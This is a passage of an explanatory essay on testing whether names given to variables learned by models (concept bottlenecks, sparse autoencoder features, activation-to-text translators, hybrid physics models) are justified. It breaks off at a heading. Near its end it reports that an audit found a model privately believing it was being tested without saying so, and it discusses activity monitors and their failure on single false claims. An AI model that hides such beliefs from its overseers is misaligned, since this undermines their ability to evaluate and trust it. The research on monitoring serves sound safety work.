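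With the right concepts and accurate labels, correction makes the standard model better than the ordinary network. In the last two rows, correction makes it worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no answer had changed, so the decider must have been relying on the decimals. Designers can run this test without concept labels.

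The embedding model hardly changes in those rows, partly because few robots had uncertain concepts to correct. Its high accuracy isn't evidence that it uses the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues report that embedding models identify birds about equally well when designers remove up to 90 percent of the concepts.

### Concepts learned only through a rule

Concept labels are expensive, so some designers supply a logical rule instead. In these neuro-symbolic models, a network predicts concepts from an image, the rule computes an answer from them, and training uses only the correct answers as labels. Designers hope the rule will force each concept to take on its intended meaning.

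A network can get every answer right even if its variables mean the opposite of their names. In the smallest example, there are two bits, a and b, and the rule is "a differs from b". If the network reverses both bits, it reads (0, 1) as (1, 0) and (1, 1) as (0, 0), and its answers are still correct. More examples of the same kind will never reveal the reversal.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for a solution that gives the right outputs using the wrong concepts. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A car that classifies pedestrians as red lights can still follow this rule perfectly. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

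They count the solutions by going through every function α that assigns learned concepts to the true concepts g:

number of solutions = number of functions α for which rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data

The formula assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that these determine the answer. One solution is the intended one and all the others are shortcuts. In the two-bit example, each of the four combinations has two readings that give the right answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 solutions. If a and b appear in separate pictures and a separate network reads each, only the correct reading and the double reversal remain. Applying the same count to the main remedies gives:

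| Remedy | Solutions, one network reads both bits | Solutions, separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| Require that the image can be rebuilt from the concepts | 4 | 2 |
| Train on a second rule too, "a and b are both 1" | 4 | 1 |
| Label both bits in one image | 8 | 1 |
| Label one image of each combination | 1 | 1 |

Rebuilding the image needs no labels, but it only prevents the network from merging different combinations, so it doesn't rule out a reversal, which keeps them distinct. The second rule removes the reversal but requires a new set of answers. Concept labels always work if there are enough of them. When one network reads ten bits, all 1,024 combinations may need labels, but when a separate network reads each bit, one labelled example of each value of each bit is enough.

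*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses this kind of labelling with a network that compares images with labelled examples. It derives how many shortcuts remain from which concept values have at least one labelled example. The derivation assumes that the network's internal representation already separates the values.

In experiments on four data sets, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that shortcuts occurred even when the data were plentiful and unbiased, and that no remedy worked everywhere. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case in which the model also learns the rule. It derives conditions under which the data determine both the concepts and the rule, but existing methods often failed to meet them, even with several remedies combined. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic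 AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview, still lists an effective remedy with low labelling costs as an open problem.

A designer can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats these shortcuts as symmetries of the rule, much like the rescaling of R, C and η in the heated house. Its method searches for them exhaustively and then adds constraints to eliminate them.

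### What direct labels establish

A labelled example of a = 1 rules out the reversal because it shows which learned value corresponds to a = 1. If a concept's scores match accurate labels on new images similar to the training images, its name is justified for images of that kind. But the labels don't determine how the score behaves when properties that usually occur together occur separately.

In the bird data, Koh and colleagues replaced noisy labels with the majority label for each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". A network can then predict the label perfectly by recognising crows from their beaks, without detecting wing colour. It would wrongly predict black wings for a white crow, but that prediction would count as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

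The remedy is to test on images that break the usual correlations. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. A standard network misidentified 63 percent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 percent. The bottleneck models did better because many species share each concept, so during training "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds. But they still got about 7 percent of the concepts wrong, roughly twice the rate on the original photographs.

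This test covers only one correlation. The designer has to list the others that matter, such as the one between wing colour and beak shape, and find or make images in which they don't hold.

A designer can also check whether a score depends on the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The score for "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, and the score for "leg color" did not respond to the leg. This happened with independent training too, so avoiding the distortions of joint training doesn't ensure that a score depends on the right part of the image.

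Margeloiu and colleagues concede that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models. A network can also legitimately make some use of the whole bird, since it has to find the wing before it can judge the wing's pattern. Editing the image is a more direct test. Repainting only the wing should change the wing score, and repainting only the leg should not.

Labels can also fail because the annotators' list has no word for what is in the image. In the robot test, 40 percent of the robots had a type of foot that was absent from the training data. The list named only specific, familiar foot types, so the correct answer to every foot question about these robots was "no", and the labels didn't record whether the foot was pointed or flat. Even after full correction, the standard model was correct on 77 percent of these robots, compared with 92 percent of the others.

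### Correct a concept by hand

To test the decider, a user can replace a wrong concept score with the true value and check whether the answer improves. When Koh and colleagues did this for two of the ten x-ray concepts, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the scores with true values slightly increased the error, a sign that the decider had been using the scores as measures of something other than the concepts they were named after.

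The result also depends on who makes the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model. Both answered about 80 percent of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections gave the standard model 42 percent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, and the language model's gave 11 percent. The language model made most of its mistakes on the concept that needed correction most often.

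Some designers reply that a model can respond well to correction even if its concepts are incomplete and its scores leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage is often too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information fills the gaps in the list and stays separate from the part of the model that a user corrects. To encourage this, he penalizes the model during training for wrong answers it gives after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

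He tested the idea on the bird data with only 22 concepts. One model could also pass 500 unnamed numbers to the decider. It identified 73 percent of the birds, while an independently trained model restricted to the 22 concepts identified 48 percent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The model with the unnamed numbers also responded well to correction, and for each species, the five inputs with the most weight in its decision were nearly the same as in the restricted model.

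Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later found a weakness in this solution (*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). Because users rarely correct every concept, the researchers corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the penalty for wrong answers after full correction, the model usually ended better than it started. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, its average error was at some point higher than before any correction.

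A second penalty, for any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced this to 51.4 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. It also reduced the worst increase in error by a factor of more than ten on average. These increases were small even without the second penalty, but Verghese and colleagues prove that they can be arbitrarily large in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for benign leakage.

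The reply is convincing about usefulness. A radiologist can benefit from correcting "bone spur" even if the model also uses information that has no name. But a good response to correction is weak evidence that the original score measured what its name says, because the correction overwrites that score. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no penalty for wrong concept scores, but inserted the true concepts into 22 of its units during training. The network learned to respond well to corrections. Without them, those units ranked a bird with the concept above a bird without it only 81 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for units trained on labels.

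If the extra information is in the decimals of the score for "black wings", the name is incomplete. If it is in a separate set of unnamed numbers, the name can still be accurate, but the list of concepts no longer fully explains the decision. The designer of the model with 500 unnamed numbers should therefore report both the 73 percent it achieves with them and the 48 percent that a model achieves with the named concepts alone.

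## Judge names given to features after training

Most neural networks, including language models, contain neither physical equations nor a list of concepts. When such a network processes a text or an image, each layer produces a long list of unnamed numbers, called its activity. Researchers who want to know what the network represents have to add names afterwards. They can choose a quantity and train a probe to read it from the activity, or let an algorithm divide the activity into features and describe each feature in words.

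A name given to a feature after training can have three faults. A second run of the algorithm may not find the same feature. The name may be too broad or too narrow for what the feature responds to. Or the network may not use the feature in the way the name suggests. Each fault needs its own test, because ruling out one does not rule out the others.

### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe predicts a chosen quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's activity. Suppose a network takes a floor plan as input and predicts whether a sofa fits along the length of the room. One layer contains a, the logarithm of the room's length, and b, the logarithm of its width, and the later layers use only a. The logarithm of the area is a + b, so a probe that gives both numbers a weight of 1 predicts it exactly for every room. Yet the network has no variable for area, because no part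 of it calculates the sum. A probe for the ratio of length to width, whose logarithm is a − b, would be just as accurate.

The probe shows that the activity contains enough information to determine the area. But the floor plan contains that information too, and a flexible enough probe could extract it from the pixels. A complicated probe may do most of the calculation itself. To find out how much the trained network contributes, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on the activity of an untrained network.

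A probe can also read the wrong quantity. If long rooms in the data are usually wide, a probe for width can score well by using length alone. Similarly, a concept model can predict black wings by recognising a crow from its beak. Testing the width probe on long, narrow rooms would expose the error.

To find out whether the network uses the area, researchers have to change the activity and watch the output. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the area unchanged. If this changes the network's output to "the sofa fits", the output depends on something other than the area.

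### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A probe can find only what somebody has thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates the activity x of one layer by a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d belongs to one feature and stays the same for every input. The coefficient z measures how strongly that feature is active on the current input, and b is a constant. A small encoder calculates the coefficients from x. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimise the average of

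‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that this term prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the original activity. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

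The method is based on the assumption that a network represents many more concepts than a layer has numbers, but that each word of a text involves only a few of those concepts. In one test in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), the layer had 768 numbers and the autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which 40 were active at a time.

The features have numbers but no names. Usually, a language model reads snippets of text on which a feature is active and writes a description. A second language model then uses the description to predict which other snippets activate the feature, and the description's score is the second model's success rate.

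### Two dictionaries for the same activity

Write the activity for many texts as the rows of a matrix X, the coefficients as the rows of Z and the directions as the rows of D, the dictionary. If the reconstruction is perfect and b is zero, then for any invertible matrix M

X = ZD = (ZM)(M⁻¹D)

Black-box linear models have the same ambiguity. The new directions M⁻¹D with the new coefficients ZM reproduce the activity exactly, so the choice between the two dictionaries can rest only on the sparsity penalty and other assumptions.

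Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 2 for texts about cats, the second is 2 for texts in French, and each is 0 otherwise. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which we can call "cats" and "French". A second dictionary has the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

| Text | Activity | Coefficients for "cats" and "French" | Coefficients in the other dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
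| English, about cats | (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| French, about something else | (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| French, about cats | (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 |

The penalty on the first dictionary is proportional to 2 for each of the first two texts and to 4 for the third. On the second dictionary it is proportional to 2.83 for every text. The first dictionary, which is the sensible one, therefore has the lower average penalty only if French texts about cats make up less than about 41 percent of the three kinds. Above that share, the mixtures in the second dictionary have the lower penalty.

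Many autoencoders don't allow negative coefficients, which rules out the second dictionary because of the −1.41. But an autoencoder normally has more features than the layer has numbers, so it can keep "cats" and "French" and add (0.71, 0.71) as a third direction. This reduces the penalty for French texts about cats from 4 to 2.83 and doesn't affect other texts. The feature "French" then stays at zero on French texts about cats, although a researcher who saw it active on other French texts would expect it to be active on all of them.

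### When recovery is provable

Some assumptions make the dictionary unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that the activity is exactly a sum of true features, which they call atoms, with at most K active at a time. They also assume that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely, and that no sum of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling. Any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reproduces the activity then contains the same atoms, possibly in a different order. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features for some texts.

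The condition on cancelling excludes the three-direction dictionary above, where the third direction is a combination of the other two. But ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two training runs learn nearly the same directions and coefficients, apart from order and sign, if both reconstruct the activity well and three further conditions hold. First, features that are active in the same text or in a pair of texts must have sufficiently distinct directions. Second, their strengths must vary. Third, for each feature, some pair of texts must share only that feature. The result compares the runs with each other, not with true features.

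The directions can be stable even when the coefficients are not. In the three-direction dictionary, the activity (2, 2) can have the coefficients 2, 2, 0 or 0, 0, 2.83. Both reproduce it exactly with at most two active features, so the training loss of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favor either. Two runs could therefore learn the same directions but activate different features on the same text.

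Even if the solution is unique, training may not find it. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first proof that a training algorithm for sparse autoencoders recovers the true features. The algorithm adjusts how easily each feature becomes active, so that every feature is active only rarely but none stops responding. The proof assumes that the data come from a statistical model in which every activity vector is a sparse sum of features with no negative coefficients.

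### Does real activity meet the conditions?

Language meets some of these conditions poorly. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ combinations, and many are impossible. A text about poodles is also about dogs, so any two texts that share a feature for poodles also share one for dogs. This breaks the conditions of both theorems. Peng and colleagues prove a modified version of their recovery result for such hierarchies, but a weaker limit remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

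The assumption of a sparse sum may also be wrong. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found that even their own method, which is more consistent, gave less consistent results on real activity than on simulated data. They suggest that real networks may have more concepts, that some concepts are much rarer than others, and that some may lie on curved surfaces instead of along single directions.

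Their simulations show that the number of features alone can greatly affect how well an autoencoder recovers them. They measured recovery by the average cosine between each learned direction and its true counterpart, which is 1 if the directions are the same. A TopK autoencoder scored 0.98 with 3,072 equally common features and 0.18 with 12,288. Nobody knows which simulation a real language model resembles most.

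Peng and colleagues get more encouraging results by testing predictions of their theory. If atoms exist, a small autoencoder should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should find them again. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70 percent of the features had matches in all five larger sizes, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, an older method. This is good evidence that many features don't depend on one choice of size or data, but it doesn't establish that they are atoms, because a useful combination such as "French text about cats" could also recur.

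### Change only the random seed

The simplest test of reproducibility is to train the autoencoder twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the same network and the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched the features of the two runs one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once using the directions that the encoder uses to detect features and once using the directions that rebuild the activity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

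On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the two runs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30 percent of about 131,000. With nine runs on the small model, about 35 percent of a run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Longer training raised the overlap, and larger dictionaries lowered it. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with such a penalty had found that runs shared more than 90 percent of their features. The 30 percent figure therefore describes one kind of autoencoder at one size, and researchers should repeat the test on the autoencoder they are using.

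A feature with a clear description may not recur in another run. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, shared features had better descriptions, but many features that appeared in only one run also had good ones.

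### Make the features more stable

Nelson and colleagues tried to improve stability with three changes to TopK, added one after another. They allowed negative coefficients, so that one direction could represent both a concept and its opposite. They penalised features that are active together and have overlapping directions. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the coefficients in five steps. The table shows what share of the features active in at least one of two runs on the same input were active in both.

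| Autoencoder | Simulated data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2, an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 15% | 40% | 52% |
| With negative coefficients | 39% | 63% | 52% |
| And the overlap penalty | 50% | 53% | 59% |
| And the five-step encoder | 87% | 38% | 36% |

The version with all three changes is by far the best on simulated data but the worst on both real networks. It reconstructs real activity more accurately than the others, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that training doesn't find the best solution. For now, allowing negative coefficients, the simplest change, seems to be the most useful one for a language model. Naming a feature that can be negative requires a description for each sign.

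Choi and colleagues dropped the encoder. Their method optimises the coefficients for each input before it updates the directions. They had noticed in simulations that an encoder can leave large errors even when the directions are nearly right. In one case, recalculating the coefficients without changing the directions raised the correlation between the estimated and true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98.

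Across 36 settings on four small networks, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.84, and the average correlation between their coefficients was 0.78. These figures are 18 and 36 percent above the average of six existing methods, but only 2 and 13 percent above the best existing method on each measure. The method also takes more compute to train, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on models with billions of parameters.

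High agreement between runs can be misleading. When Choi and colleagues removed their penalty on similar directions, the average cosine between runs on one image model rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but almost half of the 12,288 features were near copies of others.

Stable features can also change with the size of the dictionary. One of the smaller dictionaries had a feature for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six features with similar directions, which responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Both dictionaries may be reproducible, so a researcher who reports that a network "has a feature for golden retrievers" should also report the size of the dictionary.

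### Check the description on new examples

A reproducible feature can still have the wrong description. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a feature is active on 40 requests, 38 of them harmful. Someone who reads those 40 will probably name the feature "harmful requests", which fits 95 percent of them. But the feature misses 62 harmful requests, so the name is too broad. A name can also be too narrow. If the ten strongest examples all concern weapons, a reader may write "requests about weapons" and miss that the feature also responds to fraud.

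A description with either fault can still do well on the usual score. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 snippets that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. If few of the inactive snippets are about law, the description "legal text" could score well for the feature that responds only to country names in court citations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also warns that a description that predicts a feature well on one set of texts may fail on another.

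Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for features that fail to activate when they should. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They left the feature's written description out of the prompt because including it had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this happened because some descriptions were too general.

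They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the texts were suitable, people compared the original snippets with a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature. They rated 79 percent of these texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, close to the 83 percent for real snippets that did activate the feature.

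So only 6 percent of the well-described features had this fault badly. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that needed a long context, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger. A designer who uses a larger dictionary to get more specific features can expect more of them to fail to activate on some texts that seem to fit their descriptions.

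### Remove the feature

The third fault is that a name can misstate how the network uses a feature. If a feature called "French" helps a language model choose the language of its reply, removing it should make French replies less likely. If the replies stay French and only the punctuation changes, the feature may still detect French perfectly, but the network doesn't use it to choose a language.

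Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared features from different training runs by removing them from two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which represent each patch of an image as a list of numbers. To remove a feature, Li subtracted its contribution from every patch at one layer and ran the remaining layers. Li then put the feature back, removed its partner, a feature from a second autoencoder, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if the changes differed by at most half the size of the first change.

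Li also tested whether partners had the same name. He named a feature after a type of object, such as a dog or a car, if outlines of that type covered at least half of the feature's activity in two separate sets of images.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features that received a name, of 640 | 3 | 11 | 50 |
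| Same name, among named pairs that passed | 12 of 12 | 24 of 24 | 165 of 165 |
| Same name, among named pairs that failed | no such pairs | 12 of 12 | 17 of 18 |

When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed, so even 12 percent is far above chance. But pairs with similar directions could still fail, as did 208 of the 512 pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 with cosines above 0.7 for both detection and reconstruction. Two features can add the same direction to the activity on different parts of the image. Comparing what the two features added at that layer predicted the result correctly for at least 98.7 percent of pairs in each setting, and took much less computation than running the rest of the network.

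Li concludes that too few features received names to settle whether a feature keeps its name across runs. In 29 of the 30 named pairs that failed, both features had the same name, but removing one had a clearly different effect from removing the other. A name as general as "dog" can be correct for both features and still be of little help to an engineer predicting what will happen when one of them is removed. The test doesn't show whether either effect is the one a reader would expect from the name, so a researcher would also have to examine how the output changed.

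### Can an unstable feature be useful?

Paulo and Belrose think researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as a complete list of the features the network uses. Nelson and colleagues are stricter about research into a network's true mechanism. They argue that if two runs give different candidates, the candidates can't both be correct.

That goes slightly too far, because one run may have a feature for dogs and another may have features for several breeds, and all the descriptions can be accurate. But neither dictionary would be the network's own list of variables, and a researcher who saw only one could easily believe that it was.

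For other purposes, stability matters less. If one run produces a feature that responds to nearly all harmful requests and little else, a company can use it as an alarm even if the next run wouldn't find it. The company does need to keep this autoencoder and test the alarm on new requests. In a benchmark by Nelson and colleagues, features identified concepts chosen in advance with an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909 for TopK and all three modified versions, even though these differed in stability.

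When a feature is named after training, the safest name describes what the researcher has tested. A description such as "active on 90 percent of harmful requests in our test set" can be accurate even if the feature is unstable. Calling it "the model's concept of harm" is accurate only if the feature also recurs and the network uses it to recognise harm.

### Translate the activity into sentences

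A newer method produces the description directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns the activity into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an example from Anthropic, which developed the method, its model Claude was asked to complete a rhyming couplet, and the text showed it planning to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the line.

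These texts are also names, though longer ones, and their words may not mean what they normally do. If the first copy wrote "cat" for every dog and the second turned "cat" back into the activity for dogs, the reconstruction would be just as good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a step that makes such a private code less likely. Before the joint training, both copies learn from examples that pair an activity with Claude's summary of the text that led to it. These summaries tie the words to their ordinary meanings, but the later training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions.

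Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts nevertheless became more informative during training. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, which is important because a fluent sentence can easily be wrong in one detail.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the method catches such details. In each of 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true account of an activity with eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activities, it scored the true account higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activity with one, two or four false claims, it scored the true account higher only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent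 for guessing. A text can therefore identify the right activity among many others even if some of its claims are false.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that more training with the standard method makes the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. This is partly because the second copy has to return a single best guess. The statements "the number is 1 or 9" and "the number is 5" might lead to the same average guess, in which case training doesn't favour the correct one. Lek and colleagues instead reward a text for how well it predicts the whole range of activities that could fit it. In tests on three families of language models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

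Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with other changes and also let the method use several layers and text positions at once. They measured whether the texts it produced could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, or expose something the model had made up without saying so. All the scores improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued.

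False details matter most if researchers want to use such texts to monitor a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability researchers once aimed mainly to break networks into understandable components, but now concentrate on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activity directly. A monitor that translated the activity into text would often have to get a single claim right, such as whether the model believes it is being tested, and the method did worst on single claims when compared with fluent alternatives.

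## Confirm the name by independent measurement and intervention

A variable that has passed every check so far still comes from a model judged by its fit, and a wrong model can fit better than the right one. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated drug that lowers blood pressure. Doctors choose the dose by symptoms, and an unrecorded illness causes both the symptoms and high blood pressure. Sicker patients get higher doses and still have higher pressure, so a model that uses only the dose makes the drug look harmful. A model that uses both the dose and the symptoms recovers the true effect.

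The simulated records also contain a measurement C, which shares one hidden cause with the dose and another with blood pressure. Including C creates a new distortion, because two unrelated causes of the same result become related once we know the result. For example, if a smoke alarm sounds, learning that nobody is testing it makes a fire more likely. The set of inputs with C fits the records best of those compared, but it reverses the sign of the dose's estimated effect on blood pressure. Van Aalst and colleagues put the learned effects into a simple model of the arteries. With the best-fitting inputs, the model predicts that a higher dose raises blood pressure, when it actually lowers it.

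More records of the same kind would not expose the error, because doctors would have chosen those doses in the same way. Fitting many models helps only partly. If well-fitting models disagree about the effect of a dose, the data don't determine it. Van Aalst and colleagues count agreement as only weak evidence, because the models may share a mistake. For example, a hundred networks that all receive C could agree that the drug raises blood pressure.

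Better evidence has to come from something other than how well the model fits the data. An engineer can compare the variable with an instrument's readings, change the real quantity, change the variable inside the model, or replace the model's physics with nonsense.

### Compare it with an instrument

The most direct test is to measure the named quantity itself, not a related one, with an instrument whose readings were not used in the fit. Engineers usually measure a wall's thermal resistance on site with a heat-flow sensor on the wall and a thermometer on each side. If 16 watts pass through each square metre when it is 20 K colder outside than inside, the resistance is 1.25 m²·K/W.

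The wall sensor measures a property of one building component, the kind Deconinck and Roels were concerned with. R in the house equation covers heat loss by every route. If the house has 100 square metres of this wall, the walls lose 80 watts per kelvin, while a house with an R of 5 K/kW loses 200. The other 120 are lost through the roof, floor, windows and draughts, so the wall sensor alone can't confirm the fitted R.

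A steady-state test measures R for the whole house. Electric heaters hold the indoor temperature constant for several days, and the engineer divides the average temperature difference by the average power. If the heaters need 4 kW to keep the house 20 K warmer than outdoors, R is 5 K/kW. The result doesn't depend on C or on how the model describes warming and cooling, but it can have the same error as the fit. In January, for example, ignoring sunlight would make both methods give about 5.6 K/kW instead of 5, so their agreement would seem to confirm a wrong value. The engineer can avoid this by choosing overcast days or closing the shutters.

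In *Influence of weather natural variability on the thermal characterisation of a building*, Juricic, Goffart and colleagues (2020) made another comparison in physical units, checking fitted resistances against a simulated reference building. They report that fitting is accurate and faster than steady-state methods, but that a robust estimate took 11 days of measurements. This check can't detect errors caused by physics the simulation leaves out, so a real house still needs its own measurement.

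### A correlation of 0.86

Sometimes the outside data allow only a comparison of patterns. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) studied hybrid models of river flow in Great Britain. A conventional river model passes rainwater through several named stores, one of which represents soil moisture, and adds up the outflows. In the hybrid version, a neural network uses the weather and the characteristics of the catchment (the area that drains into the river) to set the conventional model's parameters for each day. They trained the hybrid model only on river flow.

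Acuña Espinoza and colleagues then compared the model's soil moisture with ERA5-Land, a global data set. The median correlation across 669 catchments was 0.86, even though the model had received no soil moisture measurements. This is weak evidence that the model learned soil moisture, because two deliberately poor models scored almost as high. A hybrid model with only one store reached 0.82, and one whose stores were in a physically absurd order reached 0.85. The researchers attribute these similar scores to the strong dependence of soil moisture on rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and empties in dry weather will have a similar seasonal pattern.

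ERA5-Land is also a computer reconstruction on a 9-kilometre grid, not a network of soil sensors, and it depends on weather too. Of its four depths, the researchers reported the one that gave the highest correlations. They also rescaled its values to between 0 and 1, so the comparison gives no information about the amount of water.

The amount can be far off without affecting the correlation, because multiplying every value by five leaves the correlation unchanged. A later study of these models, *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026), reports the capacity of the absurd model's soil store for one catchment as 398.6 millimetres of water in the version without a network and 83.5 millimetres on average in the hybrid version.

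To justify the name "soil moisture in millimetres", a modeller should plot the variable against soil sensor readings and check that the points lie near the line where the two are equal. The name "relative soil wetness" requires only that the variable correlate with the readings, but it should do so clearly more strongly than a simple running total of rain minus evaporation. Removing the average seasonal cycle from both series first makes the test harder to pass by accident.

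### Change the real quantity

A variable can agree with an instrument because it follows something that usually changes with the named quantity. An engineer can find out which one it follows by changing the named quantity on purpose. When the method PAIG was tested on films of pendulums with three known lengths, it looked accurate at 0.90 metres but returned about the same length for the other two.

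Suppose that 60 of the house's 200 watts per kelvin escape through the loft, and that new insulation should reduce this to 20, according to its laboratory rating. The house should then lose 160 watts per kelvin, so R should rise from 5 to 6.25 K/kW, while C and η should stay the same.

The absolute size of the change matters as well as its direction. An engineer who wrongly assumed a heater efficiency of 0.5 would find that R rose from 10 to 12.5 K/kW after the work. This is the same 25 percent rise as with the correct efficiency, so a test of direction or percentage would not reveal the error. But the heat loss would appear to have fallen by only 20 W/K, half the amount expected from the insulation's rating.

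The variable should also stay the same when the named quantity does. In their case study, Juricic and colleagues found that outdoor temperature and wind speed strongly influenced the estimates. An engineer who records a calm week before the work and a windy week after it could therefore find a lower R even though the insulation works. Longer records in similar weather would help, as would comparison with an untouched house nearby. Part of the wind's effect may be real, because wind pushes cold air through gaps in the walls. In that case the name should include the condition, as in "thermal resistance in calm weather".

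The same test works in biology. A drug that inhibits one enzyme should lower the rate constant named after that enzyme and leave the others unchanged. If a neural network in the model accounts for part of the enzyme's effect, the fitted constant may hardly change, and the network's output will change instead.

Nobody can change the soil moisture of a whole river catchment to test a model. Van Aalst and colleagues suggest using natural experiments in such cases, provided that the experiments' assumptions hold. A drought would be one, but it also changes the vegetation and how much water the plants use. If the model's "soil moisture" variable falls during a drought, it may be tracking those changes rather than soil moisture.

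### Change the variable inside the model

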